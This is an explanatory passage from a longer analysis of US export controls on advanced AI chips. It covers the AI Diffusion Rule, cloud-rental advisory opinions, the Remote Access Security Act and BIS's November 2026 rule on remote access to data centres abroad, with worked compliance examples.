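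BIS also told providers to watch for US subsidiaries of companies from outside the favoured group. If such a subsidiary was involved in renting capacity to train a controlled model, the provider should ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

The Singapore company could still rent chips to run a model. It could also fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training. For a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations, that limit equalled about a week of computing on 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The provider could work out the customer's use from billing records, but to calculate the percentage it would also need the developer's figure for the operations used in the original training.

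The rule also restricted the storage of controlled model weights. An approved operator could keep them in a middle-group country only in a secure facility that a company from the favoured group owned or operated. So an American cloud company could host such a model in Malaysia, but an approved Malaysian company could not do so in a data centre it owned and ran itself.

The start-up with 400 chips would have been far below this threshold, as it was for the cloud proposal's training report.

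### The case for the rule

BIS argued in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models could help hostile governments and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also expected large economic and social benefits if vetted organisations used the models under secure conditions. Approving operators was a way to get some of those benefits without allowing unrestricted sales. It also gave BIS a way to get foreign companies to meet security standards that it would otherwise have struggled to impose.

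The percentages also served to prevent American companies from building much of their capacity in one foreign country, whose government might later restrict or seize it. The annex required operators to have procedures for preventing the seizure of chips, so BIS evidently considered this risk. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the percentages and national caps as the rule's primary means of controlling the spread of AI.

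*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the rule perhaps the most ambitious exercise of "technological statecraft" in modern history. That ambition was also a weakness, because BIS had to make rules for dozens of friendly countries to keep chips away from a few hostile ones.

### Why BIS dropped it

Governments and chip companies objected at once. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD argued the limits could push countries towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected that the rule gave dozens of countries second-tier status. Its complaint had some force, since only ten of the EU's 27 members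 were in the favoured group.

BIS announced the rescission days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) lists BIS's reasons as burden on industry, damage to relations with second-tier partners and harm to American innovation. The administration promised a replacement and meanwhile pursued talks with individual governments, starting with the Gulf states.

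Despite the announcement, the annex on approved operators was still in the published regulations in August 2026, 15 months after BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule. BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the new rule describes the Diffusion Rule as never enforced.

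### Which claims could be tested

The claim about resentment is the easiest to test, because publishing the rule was enough to cause it. The European Commission's statement confirms that some partners were unhappy, but it doesn't show how many would have bought less from the United States or cooperated less as a result. Governments that want better terms also have a reason to complain loudly.

Judging by its text, the rule would have forced some operators to reorganise their business to meet its conditions on military ties, Chinese suppliers and foreign investment, and a small company probably could not have met them cheaply. But the cost of compliance is unknown, because the first half-yearly reports, due in August 2025, were never filed. The claim that the rule would have stifled innovation is even harder to assess, since nobody had to cancel a project because of a cap.

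The prediction that caps would push middle-group countries towards Chinese suppliers was never tested, because no country's cap took effect. Later sales figures cannot settle the question either. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) explains that when BIS dropped the rule, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export law. A country that avoided Chinese chips afterwards may have been responding to that warning. Nvidia and AMD stood to lose sales under the rule, which is a reason to want better evidence than their forecasts, though the forecasts may still be right.

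The supporters' claims have the same problem. Anyone can compare the security conditions with data centres' existing practices, but no one knows whether those conditions would have prevented thefts of model weights. The limits on location would have mattered only if operators had wanted to exceed them. BIS could have learned whether they did from operators' reports of how many chips they had at each site, but it abandoned the reporting requirement along with the rest of the rule.

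## Whether renting out a chip counts as exporting it

When BIS gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, US rules still restricted where companies could ship advanced chips but did much less to restrict who could use them over a network. This gap stems from the wording of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the Act lets the President control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, which can be commodities, software or technology. A chip is an item, but a rented chip stays in the data centre, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations.

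### The advisory opinions

In October 2008, BIS received a letter with five questions about selling computing capacity over the internet. The sender explained that providers could not see which programs their customers ran. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January 2009 with an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the rules apply to particular facts. Its main answer was that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user.

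A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider was also not the exporter of the customer's results, since the customer was the one who benefited from sending them abroad. But anything the provider itself sent, such as access software or a technical manual that was not publicly available, could still be an export.

As an exception, US persons need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, even if the service itself is outside the EAR. BIS therefore already had some power over rentals in 2009, but only if the provider knew what the customer was doing, and a provider that could not see its customers' programs would rarely know.

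Another of BIS's answers is less suitable now. At the time, companies could export some computers without a licence if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud service if nobody could tell which of its many machines ran a customer's job. That is reasonable for a shared cloud, but not for a customer who has exclusive use of 1,000 identifiable chips for a month.

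BIS can also control remote use through export licence conditions. Licences for chips sent to the Middle East usually forbid physical or virtual access by companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. Chips sent to countries where no licence was needed had no such conditions.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. A foreign user sends data to an American server, the software processes it there, and the server sends the results back. BIS concluded that nobody exports the software, because the user never downloads it. Foreign government agencies could therefore use certain encryption software on a server in the United States without a licence. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this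 opinion with helping online software companies grow, because they did not have to treat each customer's use as a possible export.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that the foreign user works with the software just as if it were on their own hard drive. The same is true of chips, since a model trained on rented H100s is no worse than one trained on H100s the developer owns. Possession still makes some difference, because an owner can resell a chip, take it apart or keep using it after relations between the two countries worsen, whereas a provider can cut off a renter's access. Neither opinion weighed these risks. BIS was deciding whether anything had been exported, and it concluded that nothing had.

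The question became more pressing after October 2022, when BIS began restricting advanced AI chips. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and three other signatories (ARI, 2026) cited press reports that the Chinese company Tencent had secured the use of 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud provider, Datasection. Tencent could not lawfully buy those chips. How many chips China rents in total is much less certain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calculates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that if China rented the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as reports suggest, its access to advanced AI computing would grow by about 60 per cent.

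### The partial workaround of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS published guidance that left the 2009 opinion in place but made more use of end-use controls, which require a licence because of what an item will be used for. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns AI training for companies headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. It lists three activities that may need a licence if the company involved knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction:

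- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for the training;
- changing the use or user of chips already in a data centre;
- supporting the training as a US person.

The clause on existing chips matters most for renting. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user, so a transfer can happen even if the chip stays where it is. This gives BIS a way to control chips that an operator bought lawfully years earlier.

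Mondaq describes training a model for a Chinese company as a red flag, which obliges the provider to investigate further before going ahead, but it was not a violation in itself. As under the cloud proposal, wilful blindness was no excuse. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on its Entity List, an export blacklist, for training models that could support the forbidden uses, even if they had broken no rule. For an operator that needs a steady supply of American chips, that threat may be more serious than the licence requirement.

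BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags for chip sellers, including a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. It also advises sellers to ask cloud providers to attest that they do not offer advanced chips for training models on behalf of companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The attestation goes well beyond the licence requirement because it covers ordinary commercial models. A provider lawfully training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer could not honestly sign it, and BIS said that a refusal might itself be a red flag.

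The guidance recommends additional scrutiny of data centres that can run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, so about 14,300 of them would reach that threshold, not counting the rest of the servers. In the example of the four customers, the Beijing company's subsidiary, the reseller and the start-up together rent 1,700 chips, which draw about 1.2 megawatts. The site would fall below the threshold unless it had far more capacity than this, but the other red flags would still apply.

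The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on what the provider knows. Even a provider that can trace its tenant's parent company to Beijing is unlikely to discover that the tenant's model will end up with a military intelligence agency. The policy statement also covers only training, so it does little about a restricted company that rents chips to run a finished model.

### What the House passed

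The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals without proof that the provider knew about a weapons project. The House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

The bill adds remote access to the 2018 Act as a separate activity alongside export, re-export and in-country transfer, rather than redefining renting as exporting. In several places it also changes "export controls" to "controls". BIS could therefore regulate rentals without contradicting its 2009 answer.

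The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

Apart from that last condition, the definition is very broad. Latham & Watkins explain that the items include not just chips but everything in the United States, American-made items anywhere and some foreign-made ones. The foreign person can be from any country, and the access can be through any kind of online service. A Canadian architect's use of American design software through a web browser would meet every part of the definition except the risk test.

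The risk test is therefore the main limit on the bill. It requires the Secretary to decide that a use "could" pose a serious risk. This is not very demanding, because the use need not have caused any harm and the bill sets no criteria or procedure for the decision. Baker McKenzie infer that the bill might leave some cloud services unaffected. The version introduced in April 2025, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, had no risk test and let the Secretary add other forms of access by regulation.

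The definition also requires the access to be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and states that this requirement does not make criminal liability easier to prove. It is unclear whose negligence counts. The wording describes the foreign person's access, but the careless party is likely to be a provider that rents to a stranger without checking. BIS would probably have to specify in its rules which checks it expects.

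If the bill became law, BIS could require licences to use controlled items remotely or to provide remote access to them. The 2018 Act's penalties would apply to violations. BIS could bar violators from using controlled items remotely or renting out remote access to them, as it can already bar them from exporting. The ban on false statements would extend to statements made to obtain remote access. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS could bring cases against foreign companies as well as American ones.

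Before issuing rules, the Secretary would have to tell one committee in each chamber which risk the rules address, how they address it and how they might affect the US economy. The committees could object to the rules but not veto them.

### The narrower Senate version

Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced their own version, S. 3519, on 17 December 2025. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is narrower on almost every point.

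| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of controlled items |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and others tied to China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | The same, but outside the United States |
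| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service only |
| Risk | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

Even some supporters seem to have confused the two versions. During the House debate, Representative Baumgartner of Washington, a cosponsor, said that the bill defined remote access as access by persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but that definition comes from the Senate version.

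If BIS interpreted the Senate's risk test strictly, it might be unable to block a dangerous use in time. One of the bill's examples is training a model that makes it substantially easier to build a biological weapon. A regulator would want to stop that training before the model existed, but at that point there would be no demonstrated risk from the use. BIS could argue that earlier uses of similar chips were enough to demonstrate the risk, although the bill's text leaves this unclear.

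In the example of the four customers, both versions would cover the Beijing company's subsidiary if the Secretary made the necessary determination. If the subsidiary moved to Virginia and rented chips in Oregon, the Senate's definition would not cover it because it would no longer be using the chips from abroad. The House bill covers the start-up training a model for a Chinese client because the start-up is a foreign company. Under the Senate bill, unless the start-up itself had the necessary ties to one of the four countries, BIS would have to argue that the client was accessing the chips through the start-up.

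IAPS object to the bill's limit on which services it covers. With a platform service, the provider manages the software tools as well as the machines, and customers bring their data and the model they want to train. A company barred from renting the machines could therefore train the same model on a managed platform. IAPS want the bill to cover platform services, including any that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model, but still to apply only to items on the Commerce Control List.

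This objection seems right, because the chips do the same work under either contract and a provider could easily repackage one service as the other. The word "operate" would also extend the power to running finished models, which goes beyond closing a gap in controls on training.

IAPS also warn about how much the House bill covers. It appears to include software as a service, where customers use a finished program online, which could give BIS power over access to AI models. The Commerce Department had already told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 or transfer them to foreign nationals. IAPS say it was unclear whether this covered using a model online without receiving its weights. Anthropic shut off access, which suggests it thought online use was covered. IAPS do not oppose giving BIS this power, but they want Congress to set its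 limits.

### A power without a rule

Neither version would stop any rentals on becoming law. ARI assured senators in its letter that the Act would not impose new controls. BIS would still have to decide which items to control, how much computing power to allow, which customers needed a licence and when to grant one. It would also have to say what a provider must find out about a reseller's customers.

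This makes the cost hard to predict. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* warns that the bill could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies have built over nearly 20 years on the understanding that selling computing power is not exporting. The Senate version responds to some of these worries by requiring the Secretary to consult the public and industry, then report within a year on licensing delays, compliance costs and customers' privacy.

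The bill was affecting contracts before it became law. According to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*, which relays a CNBC report from November 2026, Nvidia warned buyers that the Act could expose them and Nvidia to legal action if Chinese companies used the chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia also indicated it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

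A broader objection is that restrictions drive customers to foreign competitors. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as munitions, after which foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips if Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, which now includes remote-access provisions, and two related bills. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

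The satellite case shows that this can happen, but the Huawei figures are weak evidence of what a ban on renting would do, because Huawei's sales grew while Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad. A ban might add to that growth, or it might leave Chinese companies with less computing power if Huawei could not make enough chips. ARI argues in its letter that Chinese manufacturers cannot meet demand, and quotes a Tencent executive who called the shortage of chips and computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI.

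The sponsors' main reply is that it makes little sense to stop a company buying a chip and then let it rent the same one. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), McCormick calls for remote access to get the same scrutiny as possession where national security is at risk. This is a good argument for giving BIS the power to control remote access, but it does not show how strictly BIS should use that power. Renting to a company from an embargoed country may be less dangerous than selling to it if the provider can watch for misuse and end the contract.

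### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate has not passed either version as a separate bill. In November 2026, BIS issued its own rule on remote access, but there is a dispute over whether existing law authorises it.

Congress may still pass a form of the Remote Access Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the AI Overwatch Act includes provisions backed by McCormick to stop Chinese AI companies using advanced chips in overseas data centres. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the act to the defence bill, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the services and customers it would cover were not known.

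The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so this is probably the proposal's best chance so far. The chip measures have also survived the reconciliation of the House and Senate versions, which is when the White House usually lobbies for final changes. In 2025, lobbying led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill. Congress still has to pass the 2026 bill.

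H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 will lapse if Congress has not passed the measure by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress convenes. Their sponsors will then have to start again, as Lawler did after the 2024 bill stalled, and the House's vote of 369 to 22 will not carry over. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers. This need not hurt the proposal, since Wyden and Coons are Democrats and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports the AI Overwatch Act.

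## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips abroad

On 19 November 2026, the United States began restricting the rental of advanced chips abroad without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to supply such chips to a foreign data centre that will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. China is the main target, but the list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also includes Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua. The document is an "interim final rule", which binds companies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

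The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS issued it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that a week earlier Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the same week after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

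### What needs a licence

The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It is an end-use control, and it requires a licence when four conditions are met:

- a company exports, re-exports (ships from one foreign country to another) or transfers advanced AI chips, servers containing them, or related software or technology;
- the items are going to a data centre outside the United States;
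- the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies;
- the company making the transaction knows this at the time.

As in BIS's earlier rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS decides licence applications case by case and allows none of the usual licence exceptions. It can also notify an individual company that it needs a licence for particular customers or destinations.

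The control also applies to chips inside foreign-made servers. US export rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers cannot use this exemption if they know the server will serve restricted companies above the threshold.

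BIS's guidance of May 2025 covered only training for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The new control is not limited to training or to those purposes. A Chinese retailer that rents chips to run a shopping assistant counts towards the threshold just as a laboratory training a new model does. BIS argues that computing on this scale can support military and intelligence work whether the customer is training models or running them.

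### How much computing the threshold allows

A limit of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to about 758 of the faster H100s, each of which has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the limit by 16 gives the chips' combined peak speed at 16-bit precision, 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that peak, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size that the cloud proposal would have made providers report, would take them more than ten years.

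The threshold is therefore far below what a company needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. 758 H100s draw about 531 kilowatts, whereas BIS's 2025 guidance called for extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more. WilmerHale call the limit notably low and note that the Diffusion Rule let small buyers import more than twice as much without a licence. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Diffusion Rule's limit covered all the chips a buyer received, while the new limit covers only the capacity that restricted companies can use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs no licence under § 744.24 if restricted companies rent only 700 of them.

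National Law Review calculates what the limit means for different hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks is a small order for a cloud company. Each new generation of chips will bring smaller customers under the rule unless BIS raises the limit.

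Because the limit measures capacity and not work done, a restricted company can rent 700 H100s for years without exceeding it.

### Adding up sites and customers

The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing the customer's chips between them. Data centres are linked if their physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest.

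Sites with no such link each have their own limit, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. But it could easily run copies of a finished model at all ten sites. The limit therefore restricts training models more than running them, although BIS wrote it to cover both.

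The rule is less clear about how to count several restricted companies at one site. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that it does not resolve whether operators must add the companies' totals together. The preamble, in which BIS explains the rule, refers to "an entity" in one sentence and to "companies" in the next. The operative text uses the plural, which suggests that operators must combine the totals. The rule's purpose suggests the same, because otherwise an operator could rent 757 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies, 7,570 in all, without a licence. But if the totals are combined, a small new customer can push an operator over the limit and create a licence requirement for everyone else. Until BIS settles the point, a cautious operator will use the combined total.

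The words "to or for" extend the control to customers' customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's preamble includes access for an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training or provides models to one. The last category is very broad. Suppose a French developer rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand and sells access to its model to thousands of customers, including one restricted company in Shanghai. The developer falls into this category, but it would be odd to count all 2,000 chips as serving the Shanghai company, and the rule gives no obvious way to work out a smaller share.

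### What the seller has to find out

A chip seller cannot see who will rent the chips, so the rule, in a note to § 744.24, requires the seller to obtain enough information from the data centre about its know-your-customer checks, and to be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

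This goes further than the basic test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A firm in Singapore with a controlling shareholder in Shanghai might pass that test but would show up in the checks. Holland & Knight think the note may extend "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day describe companies owned or controlled by Chinese individuals as restricted outright. Sellers will probably treat such cases as needing a licence, whichever reading is correct.

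If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence. Under the cloud proposal, by contrast, a provider that asked reasonable questions and learned nothing suspicious was mostly safe.

The arrangement puts some pressure on operators, because they need new chips and few companies sell them. An operator that has never asked a reseller to name its customers now has a commercial reason to do so. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information, and that companies may have to amend agreements at several levels of the chain.

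BIS will learn less than it would have under the validated end-user programme, which required approved data centres to report their customers every six months. Under the new rule, the seller keeps the information unless BIS asks for it. A data centre could also still get its chips by giving the seller false records that are complete and plausible, since nothing would alert the seller.

### Chips that are already installed

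The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for another purpose and later uses them to serve restricted companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. According to National Law Review (2026), the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must then obtain a licence, even if it took no part in the original import. WilmerHale find no exception for data centres run by American companies.

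Sellers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient that such a change will need BIS's permission. But BIS has no direct way to detect the change, and would normally learn of it from a seller, a competitor, an investigation or the operator itself.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies before 19 November have a separate deadline. They must obtain a licence within 90 days if they want to continue, which means by 17 February 2027, and merely applying by then is not enough. BIS uses the phrase "significant volume of compute power" for the services that need a licence, without expressly defining it. WilmerHale think it probably means the same 12,000,000 TPP. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to anyone planning to expand. (Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule had 30 days to arrive under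 the old rules.)

### The exception for recommender systems

Operators do not need a licence under § 744.24 for computing that restricted companies use only for "commercial recommender systems". These are tools that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the system that chooses the next video on a social media app. The definition excludes any system that its owner designs or uses to generate new content. BIS says recommenders do not pose the same security threat, but it requires a report on each arrangement.

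The exception covers a large and mostly harmless business, but it is difficult to verify that a customer qualifies. A provider that cannot see its customer's code would have to rely on the customer's word or infer the use from the pattern of activity. The word "exclusively" makes verification harder, because a customer that qualifies in March would stop qualifying if it tested a chatbot on the same cluster in April.

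### Licences for five countries

A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips and servers sent to or moved within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. In deciding applications, it looks at US security interests, the quality of the country's export controls and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. A data-centre operator's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on the host country's government. BIS can add more countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions. Holland & Knight also describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

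The five-country requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided the supplier reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the following month. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, and the product, TPP, quantity and date. They will therefore show BIS how many chips American cloud companies receive in each country, but not how much computing each tenant later rents.

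The exemption gives American companies an advantage over local operators, which have to wait for a licence before they can expand. American companies must still comply with § 744.24. An American company can install 10,000 chips in Thailand without a licence if it files monthly reports, but it needs a licence if it knows that restricted companies will rent 1,000 H100s there.

### The four customers in Johor

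Suppose the data centre with four customers is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a Malaysian company owns and runs it. All its chips are the faster H100s.

| Customer | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Position under § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic hospital group | Any number | Depends on number | Does not count |
| Subsidiary of a Beijing company | 1,000 | 15,832,000 | Exceeds the limit alone |
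| Singapore reseller | 300 | 4,749,600 | Depends on its customers |
| Start-up training a model for a Chinese company | 400 | 6,332,800 | Counts, but is below the limit alone |

Local incorporation does not exempt the subsidiary, because its ultimate parent is in Beijing. The operator was already renting to the subsidiary before the rule, so the operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

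The operator might prefer to reduce the subsidiary's rental to 700 chips, or 11,082,400 TPP. That would be enough if each restricted company had its own limit. But if the start-up's chips also count, the total is 1,100 chips and 17,415,200 TPP, which is over the limit. Ending the subsidiary's contract would be enough on either reading. Even if all the reseller's customers were restricted companies, they and the start-up would together have 700 chips, and the operator could rent out 57 more without crossing the limit.

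The cloud proposal's identity checks would have missed the start-up's Chinese client, but under § 744.24 the start-up's chips count because of that client. The operator still has to find out that the client exists, and can do so only by asking the start-up about its business.

The reseller, a tenant with only 300 chips, may cause the most trouble in practice. If it refuses to name its customers, the operator may be unable to answer a supplier's questions when buying more chips. The supplier would then have to treat the missing answers as a red flag, and the operator might lose the shipment.

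The hospital's own rental is not restricted, but any additional chips bought for the hospital will need a licence under the five-country requirement because the operator is Malaysian.

### Why chips in the United States fall outside the rule

If the same data centre were in Virginia, § 744.24 would not require a licence for the Beijing company's subsidiary to keep all 1,000 chips. The section restricts exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and National Law Review points out that US export rules define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A chip that moves from an American warehouse to an American data centre has not left the country, even if the data centre gets a new tenant. BIS's preamble likewise refers to data centres outside the United States.

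The result seems at odds with the rule's aim of keeping computing power from Chinese companies. One defence is that the government can investigate a data centre more easily at home, and can order an American provider to cut off a customer. But BIS has not finalised its proposed rule requiring American providers to identify their foreign customers. A restricted company that moved its rental from Johor to Virginia would therefore leave the stricter scheme for a country where providers have no equivalent duty. Other US restrictions, such as those on helping with weapons programmes, would still apply.

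### Whether BIS needed a new statute

The law firm WilmerHale questions whether the 2018 export control statute authorises all of the rule, because BIS has advised since 2009 that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that it thought it needed more authority. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access.

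BIS's case is strongest when somebody sells a chip. The sale is an export or re-export, and BIS has long required licences for exports because of how the buyer will use the goods. BIS would be regulating the shipment, with the rental as the end use. The 2009 opinion does not prevent BIS from asking about a data centre's tenants before it allows a shipment there.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed, where BIS relies on the broad definition of an in-country transfer that it applied to data centres in May 2025. If renting to a new customer can be a transfer, many ordinary cloud services could become transfers whenever BIS chose to restrict them, and the 2009 opinion would protect very little. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position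 without entirely overturning it.

The 90-day deadline for existing services is the hardest part of the rule to justify, because an operator that keeps the same chips and the same Chinese tenant exports nothing. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS may have seen this problem, since the stated consequence of missing the deadline is a restriction on future exports, which BIS clearly has the power to impose.

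Neither Lawler's speech nor BIS's support for the bill settles what the 2018 Act means, though challengers would cite both. An agency can ask for clearer authority to avoid a lawsuit even if it thinks it already has enough. If Congress includes remote-access provisions in the annual defence bill, the dispute will matter mainly for conduct before those provisions take effect.

### What "for an entity" meant in 2023

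BIS also claims that some rentals have needed a licence since November 2023. An older provision, § 744.23(a)(3), requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" that is a restricted company. Most companies took the entity to mean the recipient of the chips. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says that the provision has always also covered exports on behalf of a restricted company, for instance if that company bought the chips indirectly or was the main remote user of the data centre's computing power. BIS defines a main user as one with "greater than 50 percent of total compute", and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

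This test has no minimum size. A restricted company using 60 chips in a data centre of 100 would meet it, while one using 40,000 of 100,000 would not (though § 744.24 would now apply to the larger rental). In Johor, the Beijing company's subsidiary would use more than half of the computing if the hospital had fewer than 300 chips and the site had no other tenants. On BIS's reading, the site's supplier might then have needed a licence years ago.

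The word "for" gives BIS some support. Someone who buys a chip for a friend does not intend to keep it, and a licence requirement that applied only to the recipient would be easy to avoid through an intermediary. BIS's example of an indirect purchase fits this meaning. But a tenant neither buys nor receives the chips. The 50 per cent figure also appears only in the 2026 preamble, not in the text BIS adopted in 2023.

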